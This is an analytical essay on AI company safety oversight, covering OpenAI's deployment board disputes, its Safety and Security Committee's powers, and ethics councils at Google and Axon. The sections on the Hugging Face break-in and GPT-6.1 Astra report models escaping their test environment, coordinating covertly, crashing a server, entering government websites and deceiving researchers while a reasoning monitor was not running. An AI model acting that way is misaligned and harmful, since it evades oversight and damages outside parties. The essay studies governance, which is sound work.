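In a 2023 statement for the British government's AI safety summit, OpenAI wrote that the Deployment Safety Board it ran with Microsoft "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On that wording, the board could veto such deployments by either company. Microsoft, in its own statement for the summit, used the word "review" and explained the procedure. Staff prepared a file on each model, recording how the two companies had looked for, measured and dealt with risks. The file could include the results of outside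 evaluations and of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a second review of its own on the finished product.

Microsoft did not name the joint board's members, so outsiders could not tell how many of them worked for the people whose launches they judged. The threshold for review was not published either, so outsiders cannot tell which launches needed the board's approval. Insiders may have had trouble too, since all three known disputes were about whether the board had to approve something or already had. In August 2024 two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman asking what the threshold was, how the board reached its decisions and when a product could bypass review.

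### The Bing test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 on people who did not know they were using it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft reportedly ran the test against OpenAI's advice and bypassed the joint board.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft did not tell them about the test at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, says Altman allowed it to go ahead. If Altman heard of the launch only afterwards, he was bypassed too, and his only fault was keeping quiet about it.

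The accounts agree on the silence. TBPN Digest (2025), which condenses reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman and Brockman sat through a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors without mentioning the breach, and that an independent director learned of it in a hallway conversation afterwards. Madhyamam identifies the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told The New Yorker that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

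The public found out in 2024. Warren and Trahan recount that Microsoft at first denied the test had used GPT-4, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and reporters pressed the company. Until May 2024, former employees had a strong reason to stay silent, because OpenAI's contracts could strip them of all their vested shares if they criticised OpenAI. A bypass had kept the facts from the safety board, and these contracts made it less likely that anyone else would learn them.

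Microsoft had a reasonable case for testing with real users. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi, who told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." A limited test exposes fewer people to whatever goes wrong, and it may reveal faults that specialists would never find. Microsoft could have used these arguments to ask the joint board to approve a small test, but they don't justify running one without asking.

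Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, thought the India test carried little risk but said the company needed "to set strong precedents". The low stakes make the bypass look worse in one respect, since a company that won't wait for its safety board to review a weak model gives no reason to expect it will wait with a dangerous one. But they also make the bypass weaker evidence of how the company will treat later reviews, because managers may skip a review they consider a formality and still take the next one seriously.

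Mowshowitz disputes that the stakes were low. He argues that records of the chatbot's odd behaviour ended up in the text that companies use to train later models, and so may have permanently influenced them. That is speculative, but reviewers might have raised this sort of objection beforehand.

Microsoft's wider launch of the Bing chatbot is a useful comparison. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building it on an unreleased version of GPT-4, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Although the warning came from a business partner and didn't stop the launch, people could quote it when the chatbot misbehaved.

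### The approvals that Toner checked

That same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an independent director, asked for the documentation and found that the board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting. In a thread quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Ronan Farrow, one of the New Yorker reporters, adds that the most controversial features were among those the board had not approved.

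It is unclear whether OpenAI released the other two features without approval or obtained it later, so it may not have bypassed the safety board. The harm came from the false report of approval. The directors had authority over the safety board and could have insisted that executives respect it, but a director who is told that the safety board has approved a release has no reason to ask further questions. A false report of approval therefore keeps the directors from protecting the safety board, in addition to undermining the safety board itself.

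Toner needed only one request to discover the discrepancy. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she raised the chance that the principal knows the facts, and she did so with little effort by using records the safety board had already made. However, a director has to suspect something before she asks. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, as Silicon UK reported.

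### The model that Altman said needed no review

The best evidence on any of the three disputes comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, she testified that Altman had falsely told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she then checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that the two men's accounts did not match, and that she sent the model to the board as a precaution.

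Mowshowitz, drawing on Hagey, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Although he is a harsh critic of Altman, he thinks deciding to skip the review would have been "not crazy", and objects instead to the false statement about the lawyers. The need for a review was arguable because the joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a rule based on capability does not specify how different a successor must be to require a new review.

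Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, went further than Murati. He asked an expert witness, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Turbo is the model Murati described, her sworn account contradicts that assumption, because she said the review took place. Her account deserves more weight because she has first-hand knowledge and Schizer was answering a hypothetical question.

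On her account, the case reached the safety board because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her, knew whom to ask and had enough authority to send the model for review herself. A junior manager with the same doubts might not have known whom to ask or had the authority to act.

### How the disputes reached the directors

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a member of its board of directors, testified that he had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before November 2023. He collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, including the supposed legal advice about Turbo, many of them supported by screenshots from Murati. In a 52-page memo to the directors, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

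On 16 November 2023 the directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner told the Wall Street Journal soon afterwards that the reason was lost trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that its outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not motivate the decision.

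The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot rely on what they hear about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product alarms them. But the skipped and misreported reviews were only part of the case. The directors also complained that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and Hagey reported that Altman had falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

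The dismissal was reversed within days. The directors would not explain their reasons in detail, partly, in Mowshowitz's reading, to protect Murati as a source. She and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

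The Verge (2026) reported that Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. In one, Altman wrote that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rejected an arrangement proposed by the director Adam D'Angelo. Altman returned as chief executive, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Altman's defence and the verdict

Altman denied the central charge. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings" and a breakdown of trust. A misunderstanding is at least possible in the case of the GPT-4 features, since a busy executive could have confused a review in progress with a finished one. It is harder to see one in the case of the legal advice, though Altman and Kwon could have come away from the same conversation with different ideas of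 what Kwon had said.

J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board of directors in August 2024, testified that he had not seen the company put profit before safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. His testimony covers the company after the disputes of 2022 and 2023, which he could not have observed. Murati now runs a rival company, which gives her a possible motive to criticise Altman, but she had supported his return and described her complaints as "completely management related".

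The court never ruled on whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review, because it dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late. On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury took less than two hours to reach that finding, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk said he would appeal.

### Cause or symptom

The India test could have weakened the safety board only if people who made launch decisions heard about it and concluded that they could skip approval too. Few people at OpenAI seem to have heard about it, and even the directors learned of it by accident. But some of Microsoft's product managers must have known that the test went ahead without approval and that little happened as a result. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a list of every product that had bypassed its safety procedures. Such a list, with dates and team names, would be better evidence of whether the test set a precedent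 than anything in the trial.

The order of events does not suggest a steady decline either. The India test and the disputed approvals happened at about the same time, so neither can explain much of the other. When the question of Turbo arose, Murati still thought a doubtful case should go to the joint board. Toner testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). Murati recalled that the argument for skipping the review was that the lawyers saw no need for one, and nobody in her account cited India as a precedent.

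A simpler explanation is that the disputes had common causes. Altman was chief executive throughout, the companies were in a hurry, and the threshold for review was open to dispute. Each would have caused disputes in 2023 even if Microsoft had waited for approval in 2022. The bypass in India is therefore better evidence that the joint board was already weak than that it became weaker.

The November 2023 reversal is a more plausible cause of later weakness. Almost everyone at the company took part in it and so could learn from it. It also removed from the board Toner, who had asked for the papers, and McCauley, who had heard about India. Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

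The lesson for employees about final authority is less clear. Mowshowitz concludes that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI from then on, and that his assurance that the directors could fire him meant little in practice. The events support a narrower lesson, that the directors could not remove a popular chief executive without giving the staff a reason. Employees never got to accept or reject a ruling about safety. If the directors had disclosed the missing approvals and the contradictory legal advice, some who signed the letter might have hesitated, though the threat to the company's survival would have been just as great.

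Some employees stopped relying on internal channels. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff wrote publicly that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and in July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's restrictive contracts. These letters came from discontented people, so they are weak evidence of what other employees believed.

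The directors did gain formal power. *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (The Star, 2023) reports that OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 under which executives would decide on releases and the directors could reverse those decisions. A Safety and Security Committee of directors followed in 2024. To use such a power against Altman, the new directors would have to oppose a chief executive whose dismissal had led to most of their predecessors losing their seats.

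## The power to stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can stop the company from releasing a model. Since October 2025, this power has been based partly on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so OpenAI can no longer remove it quietly. Its effectiveness depends on details that the word "veto" does not specify.

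### What makes a veto strong

Judging a veto requires knowing who holds it, which actions it covers, what the holder knows when deciding whether to use it, and who can reverse the decision. A committee that can veto every release, but whose members the chief executive can replace, may stop far less than one that can block only a single dangerous kind of release but has its own testers and members whom nobody at the company can dismiss.

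A power to delay can be as strong as a power to refuse, or much weaker. If a committee may delay a release "until concerns are resolved" and decides for itself when that is, it can delay the release forever. If the chief executive decides, the committee has little more than a right to be heard. A fixed time limit also weakens the power, because the owner can calculate the most an objection will cost. If a delay lapses after 30 days and each day costs $2 million, the owner can wait for it to end, losing at most $60 million, without answering the objection.

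Sometimes management itself decides to hold a product back. The immediate effect on the public is the same as a veto, but management can reverse its decision at any time without asking anyone. The decision is evidence of what management wants, and of a safety body's power only if management expected the body to refuse the release. Outsiders can rarely tell whether management expected that.

### From recommendations to an approval right

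OpenAI's committee began without a veto. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May as a group of four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security. They would review the company's safeguards for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Altman would therefore help to judge his own company's launches, and the members with the most technical knowledge worked for him. Fortune reported that the announcement came weeks after he had dismantled a team focused on AI safety. Jan Leike, one of the people who left that month, had publicly criticised the company.

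The arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 Altman and the employees left the committee, and Kolter became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone or needed the support of the board, on which Altman still sat. When OpenAI (2025) described the power again the following February, it did not mention the full board, though perhaps only because the description was shorter.

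The next change came from outside OpenAI. The company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's parent was a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could challenge the plan. The version first proposed in December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with no more influence over the company than any minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned against the plan. After about a year of review, both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

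Several of these concern the committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model falls within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit it.
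- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information that its directors receive.
- The nonprofit must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

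The provision on thresholds prevents an executive from avoiding the committee's objection by arguing that a model is not capable enough to be covered. That loophole had caused trouble for the joint Deployment Safety Board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the same power and calls the committee "a critical decision maker".

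The California agreement does not specify whether the full nonprofit board can overturn a decision of its own committee. The board must give notice before it changes the committee's authority, but it does not need permission. Still, neither side can end the agreement alone, and an attorney general who receives such a notice can go to court. In terms of contingent delegation, the agreements have made taking back the committee's power harder but still feasible.

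Outsiders also lack the two most important documents: the contract that creates the approval right, and the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority. The California agreement relies on that resolution without reproducing it. OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a matter of "safety and security". An executive who wanted to avoid the committee could therefore still argue that a decision was outside its authority, and the public could not judge who was right.

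The history of these powers counts against the claim that an early defeat fixes later power, at least for formal authority. OpenAI's directors lost their conflict with Altman in November 2023, but the directors' formal power to stop a launch grew over the next two years. The final increase came when OpenAI needed something from two public officials, who made the committee's powers one of their conditions. The directors' successors did not win it in a dispute with Altman.

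### Two formal requests for delay

The committee's use of its power became public on 12 May 2026, when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, and that waiting for answers had delayed the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

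The testimony is real evidence that the committee has some effect. Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI's records could have exposed a false number. He also had a reason to present the committee as effective, since he chairs it and the trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The committee's power remains hard to measure because the public does not know which two models it delayed, when, for how long or why. If both delays came before October 2025, they cannot show what the agreements with the attorneys general have added.

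The absence of pushback is the hardest part to interpret. Executives may have accepted damaging delays because they respected the committee or saw no way round it. Or the delays may have done the company almost no harm, because the launch date was flexible or the engineers wanted more time anyway. As in the earlier worked example, owners could have learned much about their leaders' support only from victories that set the company back, and Kolter's two delays may not have done so. If nobody at the company wanted to launch sooner, the delays were not contested.

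The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. As long as a release needs the committee's final review, an unanswered question can delay it even if no one refuses it. The answers also inform the committee, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, information is the main source of real authority. Managers who have had to wait for one review have a reason to prepare better evidence for the next.

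Without the lawsuit, people outside OpenAI probably would not have heard of either kind of delay. OpenAI had said that the committee could delay a release, and the testimony revealed that it had done so. Other companies' safety bodies may have similar records that no court has asked about.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking abilities, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were not supposed to have internet access. The incident is a severe test of OpenAI's safety arrangements because employees made a decision after each of several earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence of events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

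| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI employees knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages | Did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Incident responders linked suspicious activity to the test | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired it and resumed testing within three days |
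| 16–21 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Traced it to OpenAI's models and disclosed this |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face published its announcement. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledged that the software "did not run" on these tests. One employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while". OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the break-in.

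Not For Private Gain concludes that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. The warnings look clear in this order, but that is partly hindsight, since employees who test experimental models see a lot of odd behaviour that leads nowhere. The decision of 7 July is the hardest to defend this way, because by then the responders had already connected the suspicious activity with the tests, and the agents had caused visible damage.

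It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this before the break-in. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Employees bypassed the committee if they broke a rule requiring them to report such events to it. If there was no such rule, nobody bypassed the committee, because its procedures did not cover the place where the danger arose.

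On paper, the committee could have intervened. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a decision to resume a risky test is surely an action relating to safety. But its most specific power is to halt a release, and resuming a test is not a release. Requiring approval before a release is easy because a release has a date and paperwork, whereas a test can continue without an announcement. To intervene between 4 July and 7 July, the committee would have had to learn of the crash, understand it and reach a decision within three days.

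The break-in also limits what Kolter's evidence can prove. By his account, the committee had delayed releases without resistance before May 2026. If early victories build authority, employees should then have become more willing to bring it difficult cases. If they did not tell it about the warnings in June and July, either its record on releases had not affected how people ran tests, or the people running tests had never heard of it. Precedents set in one part of a company may not affect how people work in another.

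Outside oversight has had some effect since then. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, reports that the California Attorney General's office is investigating the incident. The review also reports that OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents only afterwards.

### Who paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Over the next two months OpenAI slowed its work three times. In August it paused much of the training and testing of Astra, its next major model, because the work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had judged that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. On 18 August OpenAI said that many of these workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

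On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released it within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a TechCrunch report published in Ukrainian under the byline of Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. If so, the committee let OpenAI release its most dangerous model so far about six weeks after the company disclosed the break-in.

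That may well be the committee's most important decision so far, and its reasons are private. The new safeguards may have satisfied a demanding committee. But when TechCrunch published its report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in the second half of September, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Altman told the United Nations the same week that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, as Stanciuc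 (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version that it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

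The public evidence suggests that management made the decision in all three cases. OpenAI presented the August pause as an application of its own security rules and announced the September pause in the company's name. NPR traces the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns among OpenAI's researchers, quotes an employee to explain it and does not mention the committee. Committee members may have known about that decision or pressed for it, and managers may have acted because they expected the committee to refuse. But no published account shows that the committee ordered any of the three, so they count as management decisions to hold back.

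This matters because management also decides when to start again. The two main accounts of the GPT-6.1 decision disagree, with NPR calling it a delay and Gangwar a cancellation. Under a veto, somebody other than the owner would have to approve the model before it could be released. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI still gave up a lot by withholding the model. It had been releasing models very quickly, and Gangwar reports that the company expected this one to be a major improvement, particularly in working without human help. Managers who forgo such a launch because their researchers object are letting safety affect their decisions.

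It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a veto they didn't want. A model that deceives people and ignores instructions is also a bad product, so the product team and the safety staff may have wanted the same thing. There was also political pressure, since OpenAI's president was due at a White House event on AI the next day. A harder case would be a model that customers would love and only the committee thought unsafe. If employees learned anything from September, it was probably that OpenAI's own researchers can stop a launch. That would do more to strengthen the safety systems team, which works for management, than to strengthen the committee.

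### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain mainly criticizes the committee for lacking the means to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for its charitable grants, and it still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

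Since 2024, OpenAI's leaders have had to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee has been entitled to regular reports and contact with the safety teams. It can consult many experts, but they all work for the organisation it is supposed to check. A committee that depends on them can evaluate the evidence it receives, but it will struggle to notice what is missing, such as a server crash in early July.

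The committee may have staff despite the lack of public evidence, since the agreement under which the company supports the nonprofit is not public. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the California agreement lets the nonprofit's board make the final decision. The nonprofit, as the committee's parent, could therefore insist on full-time investigators at any time. If it has not, the nonprofit is at least partly at fault.

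One reason it might not insist is that almost the same people run both organisations. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and by Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer. The agreements address this with the duty to consider only the mission in safety matters, and with annual training for directors who serve on both boards. An attorney general can enforce that duty, but it is much less help to a director who has to set revenue aside in a safety decision after discussing it earlier the same day.

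Separating the boards would not remove every financial motive either. The nonprofit held about 26% of the company at the restructuring, then worth some $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. Even a director with no seat on the company's board may be influenced by the medical research that a successful launch would fund.

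OpenAI has responded to these criticisms more by appointing people than by arguing its case. It did not respond when CalMatters asked, for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company, so he is the second director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone. The agreements had required such an appointment by late October.

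*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. The committee's makeup may matter more, because if its other members are the same as in 2024, three of the five sit on both boards and could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

Yet one member can make a difference without a majority. Christiano can understand a technical report without a manager explaining it, which partly makes up for the lack of staff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If someone with those views resigned after management ignored him, the public would notice. Overriding the committee is therefore riskier for management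 than it was before he joined, as long as he is willing to leave.

He also wrote that his arrival was not an endorsement and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Some of OpenAI's later measures could make that easier. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI brought in four outside organisations in November to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If their findings go directly to the committee, it will have a source of information that does not report to management. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out precautions that begin during research, before there is a release to approve. The Hugging Face incident happened at that stage.

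The agreements also require the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had published none by early September, when Not For Private Gain said the report should cover each occasion on which the committee had delayed a model or required safeguards, how the committee learned of the incidents before the break-in, and how many people and how much money it has. The two delays in Kolter's testimony would be a good place to start. If OpenAI published the original and actual launch dates and the reasons for the change, outsiders could work out whether the company had given up anything it wanted.

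## Advice and binding rulings: outside councils at Google, Axon and Meta

OpenAI's committee can block a release, but most outside councils at technology companies can only advise. Axon's ethics board was also advisory. The best-known exception is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Axon's board is the main test of whether early wins last, because it won a public victory in 2019 and faced its worst conflict three years later.

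### What an ignored adviser can do

An adviser whom management ignores can publish the objection, resign, or stay and try again.

Confidentiality terms mostly determine whether an adviser can publish. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), board members could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but not about a product that Axon never brought to market. They could therefore criticise a product that Axon released against their advice, but could not disclose that they had persuaded the company to drop one before its release.

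Resignation hurts the company's reputation, but each member can do it only once. Suppose a joint resignation would cost a company $20 million in bad press and lost contracts. The threat might stop a project worth $10 million, but not one worth $100 million. Once the members have gone, the company can appoint milder advisers whose departure few people would notice, so the next threat is much weaker. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman made the related point that the people who leave first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively.

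An adviser who stays keeps access to information. But Hirschman wrote that when officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War remained in the US government, their colleagues came to expect their objections and so found them easy to discount.

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, before it had given any advice. The eight members were supposed to make recommendations on subjects such as facial recognition, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019). They were to meet four times a year.

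The dispute was about who sat on the council. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reports that nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people, immigrants and the environment. The council also included a drone company executive, which revived an argument about military uses of Google's AI. Google said the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

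Google's council provides almost no evidence about first decisions, though it is often listed among the failures of AI ethics boards. No product team wanted something the council opposed, so there was no contested decision. Employees defeated the council, and many of them wanted stricter ethics than they expected from it. Counting this as an early defeat that led to a collapse would falsely support the claim about first decisions.

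The Google case is better evidence about acceptance, in Simon's sense. The employees whose work the council would have discussed did not accept its members as judges, and Google found it easier to end the council than to defend or change its membership. Some experts MIT Technology Review consulted doubted the council would have mattered anyway. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist, thought four meetings a year too few to change the course of a product, and Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a group needs the authority to reject projects.

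### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes Tasers and is the largest American supplier of police body cameras. When it set up its ethics board in 2018, about 40 civil rights groups wrote to the members that using facial recognition on live body-camera video was "categorically unethical". Several people from civil rights circles declined Axon's invitation to join the board.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products for its cameras or its online evidence store. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* states that Axon agreed. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board, and its director, Barry Friedman, chaired it.

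Axon's promise was narrower than the request. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Complex. This wording left Axon free to research face matching and to sell such products later.

The win also required fairly little of Axon, which had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. Smith later wrote that police agencies wanted the technology, so Axon may have given up some future sales, but it did not have to abandon a launch. On the earlier calculation, such a win should hardly change anyone's view of a board's strength. Axon may have given up more when it withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media, since that tool already existed. Members also credited this withdrawal to their influence.

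Axon shared information generously with its board, which reported in 2019 that the company had never refused a request for information. At first, staff briefed the members so thoroughly that little time remained for discussion. This openness fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people with a project tell more to someone who cannot overrule them. The members valued it and wrote that hearing about products early let them suggest changes while changes were still affordable.

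### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about a plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The members spent more than a year on it and designed a limited pilot. Police could use the drone only where going near an armed person would endanger an officer and where they might otherwise use a gun. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, and elected officials would have to authorise the pilot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the deliberations in detail.

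Members then voted eight to four against even this pilot. The minority argued that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year and that a remote Taser could save many of them. The majority took this argument seriously but doubted that police forces would follow the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 forces of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another.

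Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated the use of armed drones in schools and learned of the announcement only that week. Members begged Smith to wait, then wrote a unanimous statement calling his decision "deeply regrettable". Axon published the statement on Twitter shortly after its own announcement.

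Smith hurried because he feared that in six months people would "forget this pain" and think mainly about what could go wrong, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He also said that Axon had launched no product and that the public dissent proved the board was "not a whitewash". Friedman replied that Axon was years away from having anything to sell, so nothing was urgent.

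Axon had promised in its operating principles to discuss ethically risky products with the board "before launching" them. It had not literally broken that promise, because it had only announced the product. But it had also promised in the same principles to give the board a chance to discuss such technology while Axon was still considering it, and a few days' notice of a finished decision hardly met that commitment. The announcement overrode the vote on armed drones and came close to bypassing the board on their use in schools, which Axon had never submitted for review.

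On 6 June nine members resigned. "We have lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner," they wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Accounts differ on the board's size. Some later ones say 11, probably because it had 11 members in 2019, but the former members put it at 12 in 2022, and a vote of eight to four confirms this. The statement has nine signatures, although a later Associated Press story implies eight resignations.

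### Why the early win gave so little protection

Friedman and another member, Ryan Calo, described their earlier relationship with Axon's executives as respectful, and the announcement surprised the members. If first decisions fix later power, the win in 2019 should have made Axon more reluctant to bypass the board. It may have done so for a while, since Axon brought the drone to the board early, accepted a year's delay, paid for a review of research on Tasers and agreed to let the members publish a full report.

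The 2022 case was different because Smith himself wanted the product. Nobody powerful inside Axon had championed face matching in 2019, but Smith had promoted drones against school shooters since at least that year, when he described them in his book *The End of Killing*. He was therefore both the product's owner and the leader who would normally decide whether to back the board against an owner. Members could appeal only to the directors and the public.

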